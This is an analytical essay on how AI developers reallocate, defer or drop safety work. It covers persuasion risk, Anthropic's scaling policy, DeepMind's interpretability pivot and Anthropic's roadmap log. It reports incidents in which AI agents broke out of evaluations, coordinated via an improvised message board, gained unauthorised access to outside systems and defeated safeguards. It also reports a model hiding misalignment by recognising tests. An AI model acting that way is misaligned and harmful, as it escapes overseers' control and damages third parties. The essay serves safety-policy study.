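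It is hard to know how much weight to give Amodei's account. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Fortune, it found them by searching its records after the Hugging Face breach. In August, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, and it used the November delay to work on operational security and alignment. The incidents may have made managers more willing to accept a delay, even if none prompted it directly.

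Anthropic's position changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August Anthropic still maintained it didn't need to slow down. Amodei's explanation is that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer.

Competition discourages this sort of decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI says its own pause also put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Common standards would reduce that disadvantage, and Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals for them within hours of each other.

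### When it makes sense to react

An incident is evidence about a risk, and how much it should change a company's estimate of that risk depends on what the company knew before. So OpenAI's response to the breach doesn't by itself show that safety effort simply follows the last incident, as critics might say.

AI developers have very short safety records, so a single incident can justify a large change in their risk estimates. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its safeguards are good. The chance that agents will break out is 1% a year if the safeguards are good and 50% if they are poor, so the developer's overall estimate is about 11% a year. After one breakout, it should be about 93% confident that the safeguards are poor, and its estimate should rise to about 46% until it fixes them. An insurer with records of thousands of house fires would barely change its estimates after one more.

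The change in effort should depend on marginal returns, though. The company in the earlier example had put two of its six teams on risk A, three on B and one on C, the smallest risk. Suppose an incident reveals that C is larger than the company thought, but each team on C still removes half of the harm that remains. The table shows how much harm the six teams would prevent under four responses.

| Teams on A, B and C | If C is twice as large | If C is five times as large |
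|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 (no change) | 78.4 | 108.4 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 79.6 | 124.6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 75.6 | 128.1 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 65.5 | 121.8 |

If C is twice as large, the company should move just one team, and rushing four teams to C is much worse than ignoring the incident. If C is five times as large, even rushing four teams is better than ignoring it. To judge a response, a manager needs to know how much the estimate has changed, which is hard to tell from how frightening the incident was.

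Managers who wait for incidents will neglect risks that give no warning. A developer may well see small cyberattacks and minor escapes before large ones. It is less likely to see a small engineered epidemic before a large one, and a model that conceals its aims might cause no visible incident until people can no longer correct it. The absence of incidents is therefore weak evidence that these risks need less work.

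OpenAI's record suggests a different criticism, that it reacted too late. In late May 2026 one of its teams saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or didn't understand what it meant.

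Each of these events did little harm and was a warning that OpenAI had underestimated the risk, but OpenAI made a large shift of effort only after the agents had broken into another company. It has since begun to clarify when staff should escalate concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. If those rules work, OpenAI will shift effort after near misses as well as after disasters.

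A response can also be too narrow. Repairing only the server that OpenAI's agents had exploited would have protected the company against a repeat and little else. OpenAI instead added monitoring for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, and in September this caught an escape by a different route. Some of its new alignment training is more specific to the July incident, such as teaching models to stop when a task is impossible. That training may still be worthwhile, since agents will meet impossible tasks in many other settings.

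### What the shifts displaced

Whether these shifts took effort away from other risks depends on where the people and chips came from. Most of the evidence suggests they came from products and from work on making models more capable. Anthropic's 150 engineers came from product work, and the technical staff it had moved by November came mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment, at what it called significant cost and delay to frontier research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) similarly describes a pause in training and a shift of resources towards safety. Transfers like these increase the total safety effort. In the six-team example, the company would gain a seventh team to put on C, and B could keep all three of its teams.

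Some safety work probably still lost time. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. In mid-August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research, which would have shortened the delay but not removed it. The halt from 20 September to 1 October covered evaluations as well as training, so OpenAI presumably couldn't run some of its tests for dangerous abilities then.

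We have much less evidence about risks that played no part in the incidents. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides one useful case. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. The method had to match the combined efforts of all outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027, but it finished on 6 October, after it had begun moving engineers into security.

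The shift to security therefore doesn't seem to have delayed this part of Anthropic's work on biological misuse. But the project had a published goal and a deadline, which made it harder to neglect. If Anthropic had taken people from a project with neither, outsiders would probably not have noticed.

Even engineers brought in from outside the safety teams take up some of those teams' time. A product engineer may fix security flaws within days but need months to contribute to alignment research. Experienced staff have to train the newcomers and check their work. With more than 100 people arriving at once, this work could occupy many of the managers who would otherwise handle less urgent risks. Neither company has published an estimate of how much time this takes.

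## What happens when a developer drops or defers a whole category of risk?

Removing a whole risk from a policy is a bigger step than moving engineers to security, which is easy to reverse, because the developer no longer has to test for that risk before a release or hold a model back because of it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and moved two other risks, long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological weapons, to its Research category. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise, covering every risk in its policy, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

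### Persuasion

OpenAI began tracking persuasion in 2023 because models might make it very cheap. Changing someone's mind usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could do the same for almost nothing. OpenAI (2023) defined four levels, mostly by comparison with human persuaders:

- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person
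- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its safeguards in place.

When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it stopped assessing models for that risk before release, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company would still ban political campaigning with its products, investigate influence operations and support laws on labelling the origin of content. It also still studies deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), which the 2023 persuasion tests had covered, as part of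 its research on undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that other OpenAI teams and society can deal with moderately persuasive models, but he doubts that any society could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also argues that slow harm from persuasion could be irreversible, because the model might persuade the people who would have to stop it.

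The experts who spoke to Goldman and Kahn disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, pointed to especially exposed people, such as children and those living under authoritarian governments. She was in effect objecting to OpenAI's severity bar, since a harm can ruin individual lives without killing thousands. But an anonymous AI safety researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the risk. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

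Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, building on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google evidently concluded that it could define a threshold, though defining one is easier than showing that a test predicts real harm.

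In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on one of its risk lists, as the EU Code of Practice requires. It set three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and called its approach to manipulation exploratory. It argued that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, and did not commit to measuring the risk before each release.

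The best evidence on how persuasive models have become appeared the following month in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved them.

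| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, which cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

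In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These results provide little evidence about whether the risk meets OpenAI's severity criterion. Nobody in the experiments was seriously harmed, and the results don't establish how a 13-point shift on a policy question would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A scam that took $500 from each of 400 million people would do $200 billion in damage, for example, but the experiments don't show that a model could carry one out.

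The study bears more directly on whether the harm is reversible. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This supports OpenAI's view that society can recover. But a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs its effect to last only a day, and nobody can take back the votes. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which partly supports Mowshowitz's worry that people might not realise they need to respond.

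Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to decide what such results meant for its models, but it no longer had to once it dropped the category. On this evidence, AI systems were well above the conversational benchmark for Medium, since they moved people almost three times as far as random members of the public did. Whether that amounts to a "country-wide change agent" is unclear, because OpenAI never defined the phrase numerically. If OpenAI had decided that it did, the old rules would have blocked release until safeguards reduced the risk.

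### Nuclear and radiological weapons

In 2023 OpenAI treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a single Tracked Category. In 2025 it kept chemical and biological weapons there and made radiological and nuclear weapons a Research Category. OpenAI argued that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of classified knowledge. The need for material and equipment makes it less likely that a model's help would be enough to build one. The secrecy means that OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

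OpenAI still does some work on the risk. It trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons, tests whether they do, and says it will consult US national security officials about how to assess the danger.

This change attracted much less criticism. Mowshowitz was content with it because he considers biological weapons by far the greatest of the four threats. But OpenAI's reasons are weaker for radiological weapons than for nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb" spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives, so its makers need no fissile material and much less secret knowledge. OpenAI also judges that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe, which may be a better reason to give radiological weapons less attention.

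OpenAI repeated its reasoning in May 2026, and its weapons tiers still cover only chemical and biological threats. By then, Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its own policy without giving a reason. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They note that Anthropic also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without making them a formal category.

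Two developers reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence that the change was reasonable. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had explained its conclusion, since the two companies may have had different reasons or one may have followed the other. Because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, outsiders would also struggle to tell whether OpenAI's promised research has made progress.

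### Long-range autonomy

Mowshowitz objected that long-range autonomy was advancing too quickly for OpenAI to defer it until the company had fully worked out how such autonomy would cause harm. He thought a company that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to miss some, especially from models that act by themselves.

The deferral began to affect another category in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High threshold for cybersecurity. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, critics claimed that OpenAI had left out misalignment safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to catch or prevent a model's attempts to deceive or work against its developers. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that combined High cyber ability with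 long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy.

The dispute concerns two neighbouring columns in the framework's table of thresholds. In the required safeguards column, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber ability, and attaches no condition. In the risk column, it warns that models able to bypass its monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its efforts against all other risks.

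The critics have the better reading of the rule's text, since a condition in the description of a risk doesn't create an exception to a requirement. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose to some extent, because if misalignment safeguards exist to stop a model from acting alone for long periods, a model that can't do so has less need of them.

OpenAI could also have made the same argument more cautiously within the framework, which allows a report on misalignment safeguards to claim that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could have written such a report, with its evidence, and asked the Safety Advisory Group to judge it. Instead, it chose a reading under which the requirement didn't apply.

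That reading also made a firm rule depend on an ability for which OpenAI had no threshold. The company has imposed safeguards for cyber and biological abilities when it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, but for autonomy it decided safeguards weren't needed because the ability hadn't been demonstrated. The difference matters most when a company doesn't yet know how to test for an ability, because the tests may miss an ability the model has.

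The Hugging Face breach five months later made the dispute look more serious. The agents reportedly worked alone for days. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had complained in February, told Nolan that the model clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, OpenAI's condition had been met by July, and large-scale internal use required the misalignment safeguards.

But the breach doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and models now improve a lot in five months. It also doesn't show that following the critics' reading of the rule would have prevented it. The rule covers large-scale internal deployment, but the agents escaped during an evaluation, so OpenAI might have complied fully and still left that evaluation unmonitored.

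OpenAI's replays with improved monitoring suggest that the right safeguard could have helped if the company had applied it there. The downside of the deferral was probably that nothing required OpenAI to check, between February and July, whether its newer models had become autonomous enough to need such safeguards everywhere. A Tracked Category would have required it to measure their autonomy at each covered deployment.

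Since the breach, OpenAI has introduced many of the safeguards without formally promoting the category. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when a monitor detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Governance Framework also depend partly on how long a model can work by itself, but the company describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

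### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many people understood this to mean that it would stop training or deploying such models if its safeguards lagged, even if no other developer did. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors did. It moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the whole industry.

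Anthropic argued mainly that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards determine the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to study the most capable models and to influence policy. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had another reason, which was that the old policy gave its staff an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring it could have forced the company to pause or adopt very burdensome measures.

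Critics replied that others had relied on the promise. Some people say they made career decisions because of it, and many developers modelled their own policies on Anthropic's. If those companies now weaken their commitments too, more will be lost than whatever Anthropic's promise achieved by itself. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning. Publishing a report that the risk is too high is unlikely to have the same effect if the company carries on.

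The promise had always had exceptions, though. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, a broader clause let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that this clause was in a footnote, and that Anthropic did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

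The new policy therefore mainly changes Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker safeguards and will add to them in certain circumstances. It will delay development if it has clear evidence that it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet match them.

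Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They suggested that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a promise would cost far less than a pause and wouldn't depend on what competitors do.

Developers did later slow down on their own. Besides pausing some training, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed pre-training even though its policy no longer required it to. These decisions show that a company can manage a short pause without an agreement. They don't test Anthropic's argument about a long pause, because building security against the most capable governments might take years.

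### What each reason would need to prove

Developers have given four kinds of reason for these changes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reason | Examples | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is too small | Persuasion, nuclear weapons | A cautious upper estimate of the harm, for future models as well as present ones |
| Nobody can measure it | Nuclear weapons, autonomy | Serious attempts at testing that failed, and an estimate of what better tests would cost |
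| Others can handle it better | Persuasion | A named body with the power, staff and information to act, which is already acting |
| Acting alone is useless | Anthropic's pause | An account of how rivals and attackers would respond |

A company needs more than a best guess to show that a risk is small enough to drop. In the earlier example of the grid and biological attacks, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of nine, so the company should check that it would still drop the risk if the harm were nine times larger. It should also say what the freed effort will achieve elsewhere. When Anthropic deferred its extreme-security research in May 2026, it said that other security work would yield more. OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion includes no such comparison.

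If a risk is hard to measure, that is a good reason to do research before setting a threshold, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. For nuclear weapons, it would be useful to know whether government scientists with security clearance could run the tests that OpenAI can't. For autonomy, OpenAI needed to show that even a rough test would have been too unreliable to use. A task that takes several days without human direction seems like an obvious first test.

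A developer that hands a risk to others should still do the work that only it can do. Governments can regulate political advertising and schools can teach children about manipulation, but neither can easily test an unreleased model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. They concluded that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences. This weakens OpenAI's case for leaving the problem largely to society.

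Whether acting alone is useless depends on the risk. Suppose three developers have equally capable models. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one of them to have poor safeguards, so if two already do, the third prevents very little by improving its own. But suppose each developer has a 10% chance a year that its models will break out and attack someone. A developer that halves its own chance prevents a sixth of the expected breakouts, even if the other two change nothing. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents in its own laboratories, yet the company dropped the promise for both.

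The reason for dropping a risk also determines when a company should reconsider. A risk dropped because it was too small may grow as models improve, and one dropped because it was impossible to measure may become testable. If the company expected other institutions to handle the risk, it should check whether they have. Anthropic wrote down the conditions under which it would again delay development for safety, but OpenAI did not say what level of persuasive ability would lead it to restore persuasion as a risk category.

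## What reasons do developers give for stopping a project, a goal or a team?

Developers also end a line of research, drop a goal with a deadline or disband a team while keeping the risk itself on their lists. The evidence they publish for these decisions ranges from detailed to almost none. Google DeepMind gave one of the fuller explanations in March 2025, when it lowered the priority of a branch of its interpretability research.

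### A research method that lost to a simpler one

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to rebuild those activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope each feature will match one recognisable concept, such as Arabic text.

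If SAEs worked well enough, safety staff might be able to tell when a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. But nobody has a list of a model's real concepts to check an SAE's features against. Researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations and how few features they needed.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind instead tested SAEs on a practical task: detecting prompts from users who wanted help with something harmful, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's safety training). They expected SAEs to do especially well on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

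The team trained its classifiers on the activations that 4,046 prompts produced in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. It then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some test prompts contained harmful text inside a harmless request, such as one for synonyms of the main words.

The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. It scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A score of 1 means the probe rated every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

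The SAEs did worse. A classifier that used the single best SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and it also handled new prompts of a familiar kind. But it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to do better. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also lost relevant information. On unfamiliar prompts, a linear probe scored about 0.05 lower when it used activations rebuilt by an SAE instead of the originals.

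SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. By inspecting their features, the team noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, so a classifier could have done well by looking for question marks. The team removed this clue and others like it before comparing the methods. That helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates how useful SAEs are.

Smith and colleagues wrote that this result alone wasn't enough to justify a change of direction. They also cited other groups' failures to beat simple methods with SAEs, a list of known technical flaws, and the shortage of convincing successes. Kantamneni and Engels (2025), working in parallel at MIT, had found that SAE probes generally lost to simple baselines. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* similarly reports that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong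 baseline. They had "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes their negative result more credible.

DeepMind deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) but kept them as a tool. It said it might return to the research if it saw a particularly important and tractable direction, or significant progress on the core flaws of SAEs. These conditions are not precise enough to serve as a test, but they indicate what kind of evidence would matter.

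### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and didn't test SAEs as such. If they don't generalise better, that counts against interpretability more broadly, at least for this kind of task. He argued that even an SAE that broke a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not beat a linear probe here. He also thought researchers had been choosing practical tasks on which interpretability had little chance of helping.

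A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team had based its decision on all the evidence together, and that colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent test. He added that if SAEs are supposed to be useful in practice, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. This is a good reply to Marks, because the team only needed to show that another year spent improving SAEs would probably achieve less than a year of other work, not that SAEs had failed.

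Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Position*, pointing out that the negative results came from tasks in which the researcher already knows which concept to look for, such as whether a text mentions dogs. SAEs have done better when researchers are trying to discover the concept, for example when they ask what makes people engage with a headline. A linear probe can't answer that question, because someone has to label examples of the concept before the probe can be trained.

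The distinction matters for safety because a developer can collect examples of people asking for help with weapons, but not of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. DeepMind's experiment is therefore a strong reason not to use SAEs to detect known misuse, but a much weaker reason to stop improving them as tools for discovery. The team largely accepts the distinction, and now describes SAEs as powerful for finding things researchers didn't expect.

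Later research is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. So an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well and still miss most of the features, which supports DeepMind's doubts about the old way of measuring progress. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that favourable and unfavourable studies used different features, classifiers and baselines, so their results needn't contradict each other.

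Anthropic has continued to use SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but says that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them irrelevant. One experimental remedy is to average the activations over a whole conversation turn. An AI judge chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%.

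DeepMind also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. That may have been true in March 2025, but the argument gets weaker with each group that leaves, because the remaining work becomes more neglected. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga thinks researchers have already overreacted.

### What DeepMind's team did next

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and had begun choosing problems that matter for safety and that it could test on current models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team advises researchers to try the simplest method first and to limit open-ended exploration, ideally to two weeks, before looking for a task that would confirm their findings.

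The team also now thinks it made "significant tactical errors" in its work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, because it pursued better technical scores without knowing what they would allow anyone to do. It learned far more from practical tests. On this account, those tests were the decisive kind, and the team could have saved months by running them near the start.

A case at Anthropic gave the team further support. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best pattern came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

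DeepMind also used the winning method. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that having a probe judge the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to a language model produced fewer errors than using the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The work informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini, though it did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

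Four of the eight people who announced the SAE decision also worked on these probes, as did Engels, who had reached similar conclusions about SAEs at MIT. So outsiders can trace some of the people and what they produced, which is unusual for decisions of this kind. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's wider safety team was now concentrating more on getting its work into production.

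The team continued some work on SAEs and published a new set in December 2025, announced in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The set covers every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, so other researchers can continue without the large cost of training SAEs themselves.

The probes have clearly been useful, but it is still hard to know whether the change was right, because nobody can observe what the same people would have discovered with another year of work on SAEs. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objects that scientists can rarely predict how their most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. A team that demands practical results on today's models may give up too early on research that could lead to such breakthroughs. That risk seems tolerable for one team, as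 long as some others keep doing longer-term research.

### Twelve changes to Anthropic's goals

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, with twelve entries between April and October 2026. One of its subjects is Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

| Kind of change | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 5 | Choice of "moonshot" security projects; report on data retention; proposals for policymakers; first phase of the moonshot projects; automated red-teaming |
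| Postponed | 1 | First phase of the moonshot projects |
| Removed | 1 | Data retention, after the report |
| Retired | 1 | Training Claude in line with its Constitution |
| Added | 2 | Datacentre and platform security; two new policy proposals |
| Clarified | 2 | When to update the public Constitution; a mistyped date |

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has completed a goal, and the evidence it gives varies. For automated red-teaming, it published a comparison in which its system beat the best submission from Anthropic's bug bounty in 23 of 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. For the first phase of the moonshot projects, it described the prototypes it had built and judged that it had "broadly achieved" its goals, but it published no such comparison.

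A developer can drop a goal and continue the work. Anthropic's leadership received the report on data retention in March, and in May the company decided not to set a further goal. It said that it was already carrying out a major project on the subject and that other internal processes would keep the project moving. That would be a sensible reason if goals only served to put pressure on staff, but a published goal also lets outsiders check whether the company has done what it planned, which internal processes don't.

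Anthropic promises to try to avoid weakening goals simply because it can't carry them out, and it doesn't give that reason for any of the twelve changes. The retired goal is a less clear case. It was due on 1 October. When Anthropic retired it on 19 October, the company conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. It may still have retired the goal for the reasons it gave.

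The log also covers only the roadmap's goals, so the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February doesn't appear in it.

### Postponing extreme security

Anthropic's two moonshot projects were meant to protect models against the world's best-resourced attackers. One was to build a mock research environment under extreme security, cut off from outside networks. The other was to find a way to check that a model's output came from the intended weights. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026, but on 5 May Anthropic postponed it to 30 September to prioritise ordinary security improvements.

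Anthropic's main reason was that it thought the progress it could make on the ordinary improvements would bring more safety than keeping to the original plan, even though it didn't expect to finish them within a few months. Few other decisions of this kind come with all three of the details Anthropic gave: what it was postponing, what would benefit, and a new date.

But the company gave no figures, and it made the announcement only ten days before the deadline. It might have made a similar announcement if the project had been running late anyway. Outsiders would need to know how far the work had got by May to tell the difference.

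Anthropic also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It kept the project despite this because its doubts came only from initial discussions, and finishing the first phase would give it a better-informed view. This is a good reason to continue a doubtful project if the next stage takes few resources and the result could change a much larger decision.

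In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was preparing to run models in isolated environments soon. It had also begun adding the necessary controls to its real systems. The postponed work proved useful, so cancelling it in May would probably have been a mistake. But running finished models in isolation is a smaller step than isolating all the company's research, and the prototypes mostly left out physical security, so Anthropic's original doubts may still be correct.

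Nobody outside Anthropic can yet judge the other half of the comparison, because the ordinary improvements aren't due until July 2027 and the company doesn't publish its full list. Anthropic also moved far more engineers to security later in the year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the May decision.

### A check that found nothing

The retired goal included a commitment to check systematically whether Claude's training data agreed with its Constitution. Anthropic first examined a representative sample of the data and rewards used in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. It found nothing beyond what its existing reviews were catching, so it stopped running the check routinely. A more recent check of another sample also flagged nothing.

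How reassuring this is depends on the sample size. If n independent samples contain no problems, the true rate of problems is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*.

1. If a share p of the data has a problem, the chance that n random samples all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
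3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This assumes the check never misses a problem. If it catches only a share s of them, it flags each sample with probability p × s, and the limit rises to 3/(n × s). The table shows the limit for illustrative values.

| Samples | Check catches all problems | Catches half | Catches a tenth |
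|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

With 1,000 samples and a check that catches half of all problems, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, so a million training examples could include up to 6,000 bad ones. A few thousand clumsy answers might do no harm, but the same number of examples that reward deception could matter a great deal.

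Anthropic doesn't give the number of samples or the share of problems that its check catches, so nobody else can calculate the limit for the real check. The result would be even weaker if the samples weren't independent. For instance, if staff had picked ten batches of 100 similar examples, the 1,000 samples might provide little more information than ten would.

Anthropic cites the rarity of problems as a reason for stopping the check, but it also argues that the check duplicated its existing reviews. If those reviews already catch nearly everything, a second check adds little, even when problems are common.

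This argument depends on how well the new check detects problems that the existing reviews miss. Suppose the reviews catch 90% of problems. A second check that caught half of the rest would reduce the share that gets through from 10% to 5%, while one that missed the same problems as the reviews would leave it at 10%. Either check could produce a clean result, because the sample might contain no missed problems or the check might be unable to detect them.

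If the new check catches half of all problems but only a twentieth of those that the reviews miss, 1,000 clean samples only rule out a rate of missed problems above about 6%. This could easily happen if, for example, the same AI model did both the reviews and the check. Anthropic could test for this by planting known problems in the data and counting how many each process catches.

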